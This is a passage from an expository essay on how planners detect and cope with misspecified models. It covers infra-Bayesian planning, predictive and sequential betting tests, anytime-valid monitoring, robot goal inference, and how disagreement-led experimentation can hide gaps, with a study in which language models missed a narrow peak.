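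Mathematically, a partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The planner picks the action whose worst expected result over that set is best. "The germination rate is between 0.2 and 0.5" is a partial hypothesis, and it is true of the seed packet. A planner using it would prepare for a rate of 0.2, sow 5,000 seeds and spend $500, instead of the $800 the confident planner spent.

Such a planner can still learn by weighing several partial hypotheses against one another. If it also considered the ranges 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5, a trial of 1,000 seeds would strongly favour the middle one. Because the planner is pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open, it would then prepare for a rate of 0.3, the lowest in that range, and spend 333 dollars.

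Gelb gives a case in which this caution avoids a certain kind of exploitation. Omega offers Bob a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob wins 1.10 dollars if he is right and loses 1 dollar if he is wrong. Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the correct ones, and picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Each bet looks worth taking to him because his models leave out the connection between his answers and Omega's choice. An infra-Bayesian bettor makes no assumption about how Omega chooses, considers the worst case and declines to bet.

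Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, suggest a self-driving car as an application. A partial hypothesis could use physical laws and common habits to partly predict how other cars move, and leave the whims of individual drivers unspecified. They prove that in some settings, an agent's total shortfall relative to the best guaranteed reward grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. This holds even if the environment changes in response to the agent, as long as it stays within what one of the partial hypotheses allows.

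That proviso means the truth can still be outside the set. A packet with a germination rate of 0.1 would fall outside every range listed above. A range from 0 to 1 would be certain to contain the true rate, but it would be useless. In its worst case no seed germinates, so the planner would sow nothing and pay the full penalty of 2,000 dollars. Partial hypotheses make it easier to include the truth, but they also make the planner's decisions more cautious.

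Researchers built the first working infra-Bayesian agent only in 2026. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) had it choose between two options, one of which usually earned more points. In "risky" worlds, choosing that option occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents used for comparison started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability. Regret in the table is how many fewer points an agent is expected to earn than the best policy would.

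| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, and no better than one with correct expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lowered its score by about 39 points. But every agent's set of hypotheses included the true one. The Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations gave risky worlds too little probability, which is a milder problem than leaving them out. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about wrong starting beliefs but little about missing models.

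The agent handles only small problems that have a few possible outcomes and don't require planning through a sequence of changing situations. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". Kosoy's more recent work includes *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), which gives fast algorithms with proven limits on their mistakes, but these algorithms predict certain regular sequences and do not choose actions. As of late 2026, infra-Bayesianism is a promising theory, but nobody has turned it into a practical planner.

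### When a false model is good enough

Engineers and scientists often act successfully on false models, so misspecification alone is no reason to stop. Whether it matters depends on the decision. Suppose the seed planner only has to decide whether to sow seeds that cost 10 cents each. If a seedling sells for 1 dollar, sowing is profitable at any germination rate above 0.1, and all three false models lead to the same correct choice as the true rate. If a seedling sells for 25 cents, sowing is profitable only above 0.4, and the planner, confident that the rate is 0.5, will sow and lose money on average.

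It also helps if the model closest to the truth is the one that best serves the planner's aim. Grünwald and van Ommen show that this holds for standard linear models when the aim is to minimise squared error. The model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth then makes the best predictions in the set and gives a correct estimate of its own average error. The planner still has to find that model, and ordinary Bayesian inference failed to do so in their experiment.

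A good approximation may also stop working when conditions change. Appel and Kosoy point out that realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions, as the straight lines did in Ma and colleagues' simulation. A planner can safely use such a model within the range where it has checked the predictions, but its own choices may keep it from ever checking them outside that range.

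## Which tests show that no model in the set fits?

A planner can test whether all its models are wrong by comparing each model's predictions with the data, or by comparing the whole set with a more flexible model. A planner that is learning what a person wants can also check whether the person's behaviour makes sense under any of the goals it is considering.

### Checking predictions against results

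A predictive check measures how unusual the real data would be if a model were true. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), such a check needs a source of simulated data, a number T that summarises a dataset, and the real data y. The result is a p-value:

p = the probability that T(simulated data) ≥ T(y)

A p-value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model hardly ever produces data like y.

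For seeds, the obvious summary is the number that germinate, and the planner can calculate what each model predicts instead of simulating it. If a model gives each of n seeds a probability r of germinating, it predicts nr seedlings, with a standard deviation of √(nr(1 − r)). For 1,000 seeds, the 0.5 model predicts 500 seedlings with a standard deviation of 15.8, so a count of 350 is about 9.5 standard deviations too low. The table shows how many standard deviations the counts from the small and large trials lie from each model's prediction.

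| Germination rate in the model | 7 of 20 seeds | 350 of 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 above | 11.9 above |
| 0.5 | 1.3 below | 9.5 below |
| 0.8 | 5.0 below | 35.6 below |

Suppose the planner rejects a model when the count is more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction, which happens to a true model about 5% of the time. After 20 seeds, it can reject only the 0.8 model. After 1,000, it rejects all three, although by then Bayes' rule has made it almost certain of the 0.5 model. Testing three models doesn't make a false alarm more likely than testing one, because if one of the three is true, the planner rejects all three only when the true one fails its own test.

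The result also depends on which predictions are used to simulate the data. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) contrasts George Box's (1980) use of a model's predictions before fitting it to the data with Donald Rubin's (1984) use of its predictions afterwards. Box's choice can hide the problem here if the summary is the raw count. The planner started with equal belief in its three models, so the simulated counts cluster around 200, 500 and 800. Two thirds exceed 350, which gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.67, even though almost none are close to 350.

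A better summary would be the distance between the count and a model's prediction. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, credit Andrew Gelman and colleagues with developing summaries that depend on both a model's parameters and the data. The distances in the table are summaries of this kind.

### Using the same data twice

Rubin's method uses the same data to update the planner's beliefs and to test them, which makes the test too lenient. Suppose the planner allows every germination rate between 0 and 1. After 350 of 1,000 seeds germinate, it estimates the rate at about 0.35 and expects about 350 seedlings from another 1,000. Comparing that prediction with the original 350 gives a p-value of about 0.5. Almost any other count would have given about the same p-value, so the planner could hardly fail this test.

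If a model is true, its p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tesso and Vehtari explain that using the data twice tends to concentrate them near 0.5. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes such checks as conservative, meaning they reject a true model less often than their stated rate. They can also miss real faults. Suppose the first 500 seeds came from an old batch and produced 100 seedlings, while the last 500 came from a fresh batch and produced 250. A single germination rate is the wrong model for these seeds, but the check passes because the total is still 350.

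The planner could catch this by using a different summary, the difference between the seedling counts in the two halves. If every seed had the same rate of 0.35, the counts should be similar, and a difference of 150 is about ten standard deviations too large. The planner could also run a holdout check, learning from the first 500 seeds only and then predicting the rest. It would expect about 100 more seedlings, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the actual 250 would be nearly twelve standard deviations too high. A holdout check on a random half of the seeds would have missed the fault, because each half would contain about 175 seedlings. Someone still has to think about which comparison might reveal a fault.

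Holding data back also leaves less for fitting the model. Leave-one-out checks avoid most of this loss by predicting each observation from all the others. But each observation helps to predict every other one, so the results are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari show that tests that ignore this dependence tend to miss faults, and provide tests that account for it. When data arrive in order, a planner can instead predict each observation from the earlier ones.

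Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A planner that tests a true model at the 5% level ten times, at evenly spaced points in a long trial, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. If it never stops checking, it will almost certainly reject the true model eventually.

### Betting against the whole set

Sequential betting tests let a planner check after every observation. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, describe a version that works for a very wide range of models. The planner first chooses a rival, a flexible model that predicts each observation from the earlier ones. It then calculates

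M = [the probability the rival gave to the data] ÷ [the highest probability any model in the set gives to the data]

and raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

A simple rival for the seed planner starts with equal belief in every germination rate between 0 and 1. After k of n seeds have germinated, it gives the next one a probability of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of the whole sequence:

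k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. When about 35% of the seeds germinate, the best model in the set is usually 0.5, which gives every sequence of n seeds a probability of 0.5^n. If 40 of 115 seeds germinate, the rival's probability is about 6.0 × 10^−34 and the 0.5 model's is about 2.4 × 10^−35, so M is about 24.8.

| Seeds sown | Seeds germinated | M |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.64 |
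| 60 | 21 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 35 | 11.5 |
| 114 | 40 | 19.2 |
| 115 | 40 | 24.8 |
| 200 | 70 | 785 |

The alarm therefore comes after about 115 seeds, though chance could make it earlier or later. At first the rival does worse than the 0.5 model because it has to learn the rate as it predicts. The comparison also favours the set, because the planner picks the set's best model after seeing all the data, whereas the rival must predict each seed in advance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares this to allowing the set, but not the rival, to overfit.

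### Why watching longer does not add false alarms

A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets all of it on every seed. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's money by the rival's probability for that outcome divided by the 0.5 model's probability. After 7 of 20 seeds have germinated, the rival's probability that the next seed germinates is 0.364. Germination would therefore multiply the money by 0.73, and failure to germinate would multiply it by 1.27. If the true rate is 0.5, these factors average exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

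Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. To see why, suppose every gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. Fair bets can't raise average wealth above the starting dollar, but the average would exceed one dollar if more than 1 in 20 gamblers reached 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in fair bets is at most one half.

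The same limit applies to M. If one of the listed models is true, the gambler's money is the rival's probability divided by that model's probability. M is the rival's probability divided by the highest probability in the set, which is at least as large, so M never exceeds the gambler's money. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, whichever listed model is true. Statisticians call a running total with this guarantee an e-process. Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, points out that an analyst can check it as often as they like and use the results to decide whether to collect more data.

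Stricter protection against false alarms takes fairly little extra data. An alarm at 1,000 instead of 20 limits false alarms to 0.1%, and the seed planner would reach it after about 205 seeds. The freedom to keep checking also requires more data. With a single check planned in advance, the same share of seedlings would be two standard deviations from the 0.5 model's prediction after only about 45 seeds. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) estimates that universal inference is less efficient by a factor of about 2 to 4 in ordinary problems where a standard test also works.

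Small errors take much longer to detect. If the true rate were 0.48, the alarm would come after roughly 9,000 seeds. That alarm might not be useful, since assuming a rate of 0.5 would be good enough for most decisions. To avoid such alarms, the planner could treat any fixed rate within 0.05 of a listed one as part of the set. It would then ignore a true rate of 0.48 but detect 0.35 after about 275 seeds.

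### Monitoring a planner's model of its surroundings

This kind of tolerance is central to recent work on planners that act in a changing environment. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests "robust" models, which give a range of probabilities for what follows each action and are closely related to the partial hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism. A single model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so the planner would learn little from an alarm against it. An alarm against the whole range means the error is larger than the planner allowed for.

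In one example, a machine moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. The planner assumes that each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time and that a failed move takes the machine the opposite way. But a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%, both outside the planner's range.

A bet against this planner must be fair under every probability in the range. Suppose a bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 if the machine succeeds in moving right and by 0.4 if it fails. Under the most favourable probability in the range, the average factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the planner should accept the bet. With the wind blowing, repeating this bet would turn 1 dollar into 20 after about 67 moves to the right. A bet that pays 1.18 for success and nothing for failure has a higher average return, but the gambler loses everything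 the first time a move fails.

The monitor has no information about the wind, so it has to learn which bets to make. Kurečka and colleagues used a machine that tries to move left 90% of the time to compare monitors that use different information.

| Information the bets depend on | Approximate steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The positions of the cells | 350 |
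| Only the probability the model gave to each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The slowest monitor has to detect the same wind separately in each cell. The monitor that uses only probabilities is faster, but it fails completely if the machine moves left and right equally often. The planner's central estimate is that 25% of moves go the wrong way. The actual rates are 5% for moves to the right and 45% for moves to the left, which average 25%, so the two errors cancel out and the monitor can't detect them.

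Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of robust models, betting need not delay detection. For any monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm limit, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early on every run. Their design averages over many simple betting rules. In 925 tests across 23 environments, it detected mismatches sooner than earlier monitors did and, with informative features, missed far fewer mismatches.

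A related method can help locate the missing model. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to keep a running set of probabilities that the data have not ruled out. Applied to the seeds, this method tests every possible rate and keeps those for which M is at most 20. After 350 of 1,000 seeds have germinated, it keeps rates between about 0.30 and 0.40. None of the planner's models has a rate in that range, so the planner can look there for a better one.

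*E-valuator* (2025) also applies Ville's inequality to AI agents, using it to limit false alarms while monitoring an agent's steps, but its test evaluates the agent's run rather than a set of models. Murphy's discovery program does weigh a set of models, and it has its own trigger for extending the set, discussed later.

### When a person's behaviour fits no goal

A robot that learns from people has a model set made up of possible goals. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. It considers three things the person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. A goal θ is a set of weights on these features, and it gives every movement x a cost C(x, θ).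 The robot assumes that people prefer movements with low costs:

P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β × C(x, θ)) ÷ [the sum of e^(−β × C(x′, θ)) over every possible movement x′]

The number β is the robot's "situational confidence". When β is 0, every movement is equally likely, and when it is large, the person nearly always picks the movement with the lowest cost. Designers usually fix β in advance, but this robot infers it together with the goal. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every goal, the robot can conclude that none of those goals explains the person's movements well.

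Suppose the seed planner helps a gardener whose goal may be either to spend little or to grow a lot. The gardener can buy a few seeds, buy many, or sow in a shaded bed. These plans have penalties of 0, 2 and 3 under the first goal and 2, 0 and 3 under the second, so the shaded bed is the worst choice under both.

| β | Probability of buying a few seeds, if the goal is to spend little | Probability of choosing the shaded bed, under either goal |
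|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.0001 |

If the gardener buys a few seeds, the evidence favours a high β and the goal of spending little. Choosing the shaded bed five times in a row is about 31,000 times more probable with β at 0 than at 1, under every goal the planner considers. The gardener may be saving the sunny bed for tomatoes, a goal missing from the planner's set.

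Setting β to 0 works like a catch-all that makes definite predictions, so Bayes' rule can shift belief toward it. But the method has no equivalent of Ville's 5% limit, and Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by trying a few simulated movements.

Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot did not consider distance from the body as a feature. The combined demonstrations left it with low confidence in every goal.

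The method was less reliable when the person was in a different place. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop by chance, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other paths in the same arrangement did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. More varied demonstrations make this mistake less likely, but a larger set of goals makes it more likely that a wrong goal will fit.

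The team also tested corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. To estimate β quickly, the robot compares the push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount:

β = k ÷ [2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight the robot assumes people give to their own effort. Someone who turns the cup upright may also move it slightly closer to the table. A much smaller push would have moved it that far, so β is low and the robot should not infer that the person cares about the table.

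In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that treated every correction as reliable. The two did about equally well when the person's aim was among the features the robots could represent. When it wasn't, the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. Participants did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because it had only learned to give less weight to corrections it could not explain. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that a robot could instead stop and ask for clarification, but these experiments did not test that.

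### Faults that a rival cannot exploit

A betting test detects only the faults that help its rival predict better than the set. Suppose someone fills a tray by alternating fresh seeds, which all germinate, with dead ones, which never do. The rival used earlier bases its predictions only on the total so far, so they soon settle near 0.5. After 1,000 seeds M is about 0.04, so the test detects no fault.

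A rival that predicts each seed from the one before it would raise the alarm after only 11 seeds. Instead of choosing between the rivals, the planner can average the probabilities they give to the data and keep the same limit on false alarms. In this case, the average raises the alarm after 12 seeds. In the original example, where 35% of the seeds germinate in no particular order, using both rivals would delay the alarm from about 115 seeds to about 130. That seems a small delay in return for protection against a fault the planner might not have expected. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave a test powerless even when the model is false.

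Kazlauskaite used a much larger collection of rivals to test a model of diffusion along a line, with simulated measurements at 501 points. In one case, the model could not represent how easily the substance spread at different points. The resulting errors were a little over half the size of the measurement noise. A common rule accepts a model if its typical misfit is less than 1.5 times the noise. The misfit here was about 1.15 times the noise, so the rule accepted the false model in all 200 runs, although one of the model's predictions was wrong by 15.3%.

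The errors were small, but they followed a smooth pattern along the line. Kazlauskaite's test averaged the scores of 156 rivals, each predicting errors with a particular shape and size. It typically raised the alarm after about 45 measurements, or 9% of the data. When the model was correct, the test gave one false alarm in 200 runs. An ordinary test of the total size of the errors also detected the fault every time, but it needed the full dataset. The drawback of using so many rivals is that the best one might have to score 3,120 by itself before the average reaches 20. The test will also miss an error whose shape is unrelated to any that the rivals predict.

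### Finding out what has failed

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily with the model. Suppose a camera counts the seedlings and misses three in every ten. If the true germination rate is 0.5, the camera will report about 350 seedlings from 1,000 seeds. All the tests will reject the 0.5 model, although it is true.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and Willard Van Orman Quine. A hypothesis predicts an observation only together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the planner can't determine by logic alone whether to give up the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions. Ville's inequality doesn't help either, because its limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the models describe the recorded data correctly, including any camera errors.

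Counting more seeds with the same camera would not settle the question, because a rate of 0.5 with a camera that misses 30% of seedlings predicts the same counts as a rate of 0.35 with a perfect camera. The planner needs a test for which the two explanations predict different results. It could show the camera a tray of 100 seedlings that a person has already counted. If the camera reports about 70, the planner should repair the camera before looking for a new model of the seeds. It could also count the same trays with a second instrument of a different design, which is less likely to have the same fault.

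A wrong assumption about noise needs a different test. The planner treats 1,000 seeds as 1,000 independent trials, but suppose they grow in 50 trays of 20 and some trays get too little water. In the extreme case where all the seeds in a tray live or die together, there are only 50 independent trials. A count of 350 is then only about 2.1 standard deviations below what the 0.5 model predicts, instead of 9.5. The planner can check for this by comparing trays. If the seeds were independent, the number of seedlings per tray would have a standard deviation of about 2.1. A much larger spread would show that they are not.

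The fault can also lie in the calculations. Kazlauskaite notes that a fitting program may stop before it finds the best parameter values, leaving a pattern of errors even when the model set contains the true model. Running the program again from several starting points is an easy way to check. The pattern of errors can suggest where to look, but Kazlauskaite cautions that it does not uniquely identify the physical cause.

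When a robot learns from people, the doubtful assumption is often how they express their goals. Bobu and colleagues asked participants to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the goals the robot could consider. The robot's model rated a path that dropped straight to the table and stayed there as best, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure of the goal, although all 12 together pointed to the right one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave. Demonstrations with a known purpose could help, as the tray of counted seedlings does for the camera. The team did something similar for corrections, using pushes with a known purpose to learn what values of β to expect.

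A planner could add possible faults to its model set and use the evidence to choose among them. But if it can assume any miss rate for seedlings on the camera, it can make the 0.5 model fit almost any count below 500. Blaming the camera is reasonable only if the planner tests the camera separately.

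## Why might a planner never gather the data that would expose the gap?

A test can reject a false model only with data from conditions where the model predicts badly. A planner chooses its own experiments, so it may never collect such data. Suppose the seed planner has two models of how germination depends on soil temperature. At 10 °C one predicts a rate of 0.2 and the other 0.4, while at 30 °C both predict 0.5. The true rate at 30 °C is 0.1. Sowing 20 seeds at that temperature would produce about 2 seedlings, which is 3.6 standard deviations below the 10 that both models predict. A planner that sows only at 10 °C, where its models disagree, will never run that predictive check.

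### Experimenting where models disagree

Many automated systems would choose 10 °C, because they use disagreement-led design, which means picking the experiment on which the current models' predictions differ most. A common measure is the expected information gain, or how much the planner expects the result to change its beliefs:

EIG(x) = the sum of P(m) × KL(m's prediction for x ‖ the average prediction for x) over every model m in the set

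Here x is a possible experiment, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average weights each model by the planner's belief in it. If the planner believes equally in both models, sowing one seed at 10 °C has an expected gain of 0.024. At 30 °C the gain is exactly zero, because each model's prediction equals the average. The gain is zero wherever all the models agree, even if they are all badly wrong, because the formula doesn't include the true rate.

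*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system that chooses the stimuli for its experiments in this way. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses two language-model agents with competing theories. Each agent proposes experiments that should favour its own theory, and a program accepts a proposal only if simulated results from 25 participants would tell the theories apart. This excludes every experiment for which both theories predict the same result. Murphy's discovery program also looks for disagreement.

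Choosing data points by information gain is popular because it learns quickly when the model set includes a correct model. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated noisy measurements of a quadratic curve. When the models were quadratic or cubic curves, choosing points by information gain worked faster than choosing them at random, but when the models were all straight lines, it led to worse predictions than random choice.

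A planner that considers only straight lines learns the most about them by measuring at the two ends of the range, so it may never measure in between, where the gap would show. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. If the planner measures only at 0 and 1, it will settle on y = x. That line is exactly right at both ends, so more data from the ends will never reveal the error. But its average squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best straight line, which evenly spread measurements would approximately find.

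Sloman and colleagues found that the harm grew as the models got further from the truth. The harm nearly disappeared when the straight-line models assumed ten times the true noise variance. For normally distributed noise, that assumption has the same effect on beliefs as lowering Grünwald and van Ommen's learning rate from 1 to 0.1, so it also makes the planner learn more slowly.

### A peak that two AI systems missed

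In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (November 2026), Cang tested whether language models make this mistake. The models had to find an equation for a simulated quantity y with three inputs. This quantity rises and then levels off as the first input increases, falls smoothly as the second increases, and doesn't depend on the third. It also has a narrow peak covering 7% of the second input's range. The peak raises y by up to 31 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise, so a measurement near its centre would be hard to overlook.

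Cang gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol the same 32 trials, with the peak in a different place in each trial. Each trial started with data from four conditions outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the language model received all the data and the best equations so far, proposed up to three new equations, and chose two new conditions to measure. An ordinary program fitted the equations. A trial counted as solved if the final equation predicted new points about as accurately as the noise allowed.

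| Method | Trials that reached the peak region | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bisection | 32 of 32 | Does not fit equations |
| Random sampling | 82% expected | Does not fit equations |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 |

A random measurement has a 93% chance of missing the peak region, so 24 of them have a 1 − 0.93^24, or 82%, chance of reaching it at least once. Interval bisection repeatedly measures the midpoint of the widest gap along the second input. It had an unfair advantage because the language models were not told which input contained the peak.

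The system ranked equations by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity:

BIC = χ² + k × ln N

Lower scores are better. χ² is the sum of the squared errors, measured in units of the noise, k is the number of adjustable values in the equation, and N is the number of measurements. A peak needs three extra values, for its height, position and width. These add 3 × ln 8, or 6.2, to the score with the 8 starting measurements, and 12.1 with all 56. If none of the data come from the peak region, the extra values barely reduce χ², so the smooth curves score better.

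Those smooth curves then influenced where the models measured. The curves were nearly flat in the middle of the second input's range and differed mostly near zero. Before either language model reached the peak, the point where its three best equations disagreed most fell inside the peak region in at most 2% of rounds. Equations with a peak therefore ranked low for lack of data from that region, and the search collected none there because none of the leading equations had a peak.

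GPT-6.1-Sol took 70% of its measurements at just two values of the second input, 0 and 2. Its three best equations typically differed by at most 0.68 standard deviations of the noise. Telling two such curves apart would take about nine measurements at the same point, which would only show which smooth curve was slightly better.

Cang blames disagreement-led search, and GPT-6.1-Sol did follow disagreement more closely than Sonnet 5.5. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Cang's instructions did not mention disagreement. Both models also chose whole numbers for the second input about four fifths of the time. Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that didn't. The curves happened to differ most near zero, so a habit of measuring at zero would look like disagreement-seeking here. Giving the same language model different search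 rules would be a better test of the cause.

### What happened after an anomaly

Cang ran another 32 trials with Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 64, to study what it did after reaching the peak. Sonnet 5.5 reached the peak region in 32 of the 64 trials and solved 11 of those. In 19 trials it got a reading at least 10 standard deviations above the smooth curve. One such reading adds about 100 to the smooth curve's χ², far more than the penalty for including a peak. An equation with a peak ranked first in 16 of those 19 trials.

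Sonnet 5.5 also needed enough rounds to measure the peak's shape. It solved all 10 trials in which it measured at three or more positions inside the region, one of the five with two positions, and none of the 17 with one. It solved 9 of the 11 trials in which the first strong reading came by round 9, and none of the eight in which it came later. So Sonnet 5.5 could usually invent the missing hypothesis if it got clear evidence early enough.

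The experiment used one artificial system, and Cang deliberately kept the peak out of the starting data. Neither language model could run code or use a calculator, and code would have made it easy to list the unmeasured gaps. The results show that capable models can miss an obvious feature when they choose their own data, but they don't show how often this happens in real research.

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides evidence that missing data is often not the main problem. Nine language models investigated 80 simulated systems by running experiments on a limited budget. In 268 of the 490 failed investigations (55%), the data collected would have been enough if the model had known the form of the true equations. Better data also rarely fixed a wrong equation. Of 197 failed equations refitted to data that the most successful model had collected for the same systems, only 11 passed.

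However, data good enough to fit the right equation may not be good enough to suggest it. The purchased data were also inadequate in the other 45% of failures. *EurekaBench* (2026) describes a more realistic task in which GPT 6 Astra studied how a fusion reactor responds to temperature and density gradients, but never explored whether a different kind of turbulence would improve performance.

### Random experiments in a simulated science

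Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, tested search strategies on simulated communities of scientists. Each world had 20 or 100 measurable properties and contained 2, 10 or 30 clusters of similar objects. To do an experiment, a scientist set the value of one property and observed an object with that value. A theory was a small neural network that compressed each observation into a few numbers and tried to reconstruct it. Each group of 5 or 10 scientists made 300 observations in total.

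Scientists seeking confirmation sampled near observations that their theory explained well, and those seeking falsification sampled near ones it explained badly. Others sampled near observations on which two scientists' theories disagreed. Those seeking novelty sampled as far as possible from their earlier observations. The table shows how much each strategy's average reconstruction error differed from that of random choice, in arbitrary units. Lower is better.

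| Strategy | Error on the scientists' own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

The confirmation strategy looked best to the scientists who used it, but it performed worst. Theory-led scientists collected observations that were similar to each other, which made them easy to summarise but left out much of the world. The ranking stayed the same even when these scientists started with theories trained on up to 100 random observations.

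The simulation makes theory-led work look worse than it probably is. Its theory-led scientists nearly always sampled close to something they had already seen, so they could not use a theory to predict what they would find somewhere new. Adams and Leverrier used theory this way when they worked out where astronomers should look for Neptune. The scoring also gave little credit to a theory that explained one part of the world very well, a limitation that Dubova and colleagues acknowledge.

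Choosing experiments at random also requires a list of possible experiments. Jessica Hullman (2022), in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that making that list requires at least an implicit theory of what matters. Dubova replied in the comments that experiments probably can't be perfectly theory-free, but doubted that perfect falsification is possible either.

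Another commenter gave an example from economics, where researchers disagreed about whether people's choices match Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard prediction. Each side kept testing games whose results supported its view, so someone suggested testing games chosen at random. This is only one person's recollection, but the dispute closely resembles the simulation.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments, which seems right. The simulation shows more convincingly that a planner's success on data it chose for itself is weak evidence that it will succeed elsewhere.

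### Berk–Nash equilibrium

A planner that acts for a reward has another reason to collect narrow data, because it takes the actions that are best according to its models. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the stable states this can lead to. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the planner's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and it believes only in the models that come closest to the data those actions produce. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Berk's theorem. The paper proves that if the planner's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

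One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students. Suppose students' scores vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the instructor's comments have no effect. The instructor wrongly assumes that each student's next score will equal the last one plus some effect of the comment. At first the instructor praises above-average scores and criticises the rest. Scores then fall by 0.80 on average after praise and rise by 0.80 after criticism, because the score after a very good or bad one is usually closer to average.

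The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts criticising some good performances too. Suppose the instructor incurs a penalty for this insincerity of 1.81 for each point by which the student beat the average. The instructor then ends up praising only scores above 1. Scores now fall by 1.53 on average after praise and rise by 0.29 on average after criticism, exactly as the instructor expects.

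Economists already knew that people can keep false beliefs by never testing them. This instructor tests both actions constantly and still gets the wrong answer, because none of the models the instructor considers is true. Checking the average changes would reveal nothing wrong. But the instructor's model also predicts that, among praised students, those with higher first scores will get higher second scores. The data would not show this pattern, so the instructor could discover the mistake by looking for the pattern.

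### Traps in language models

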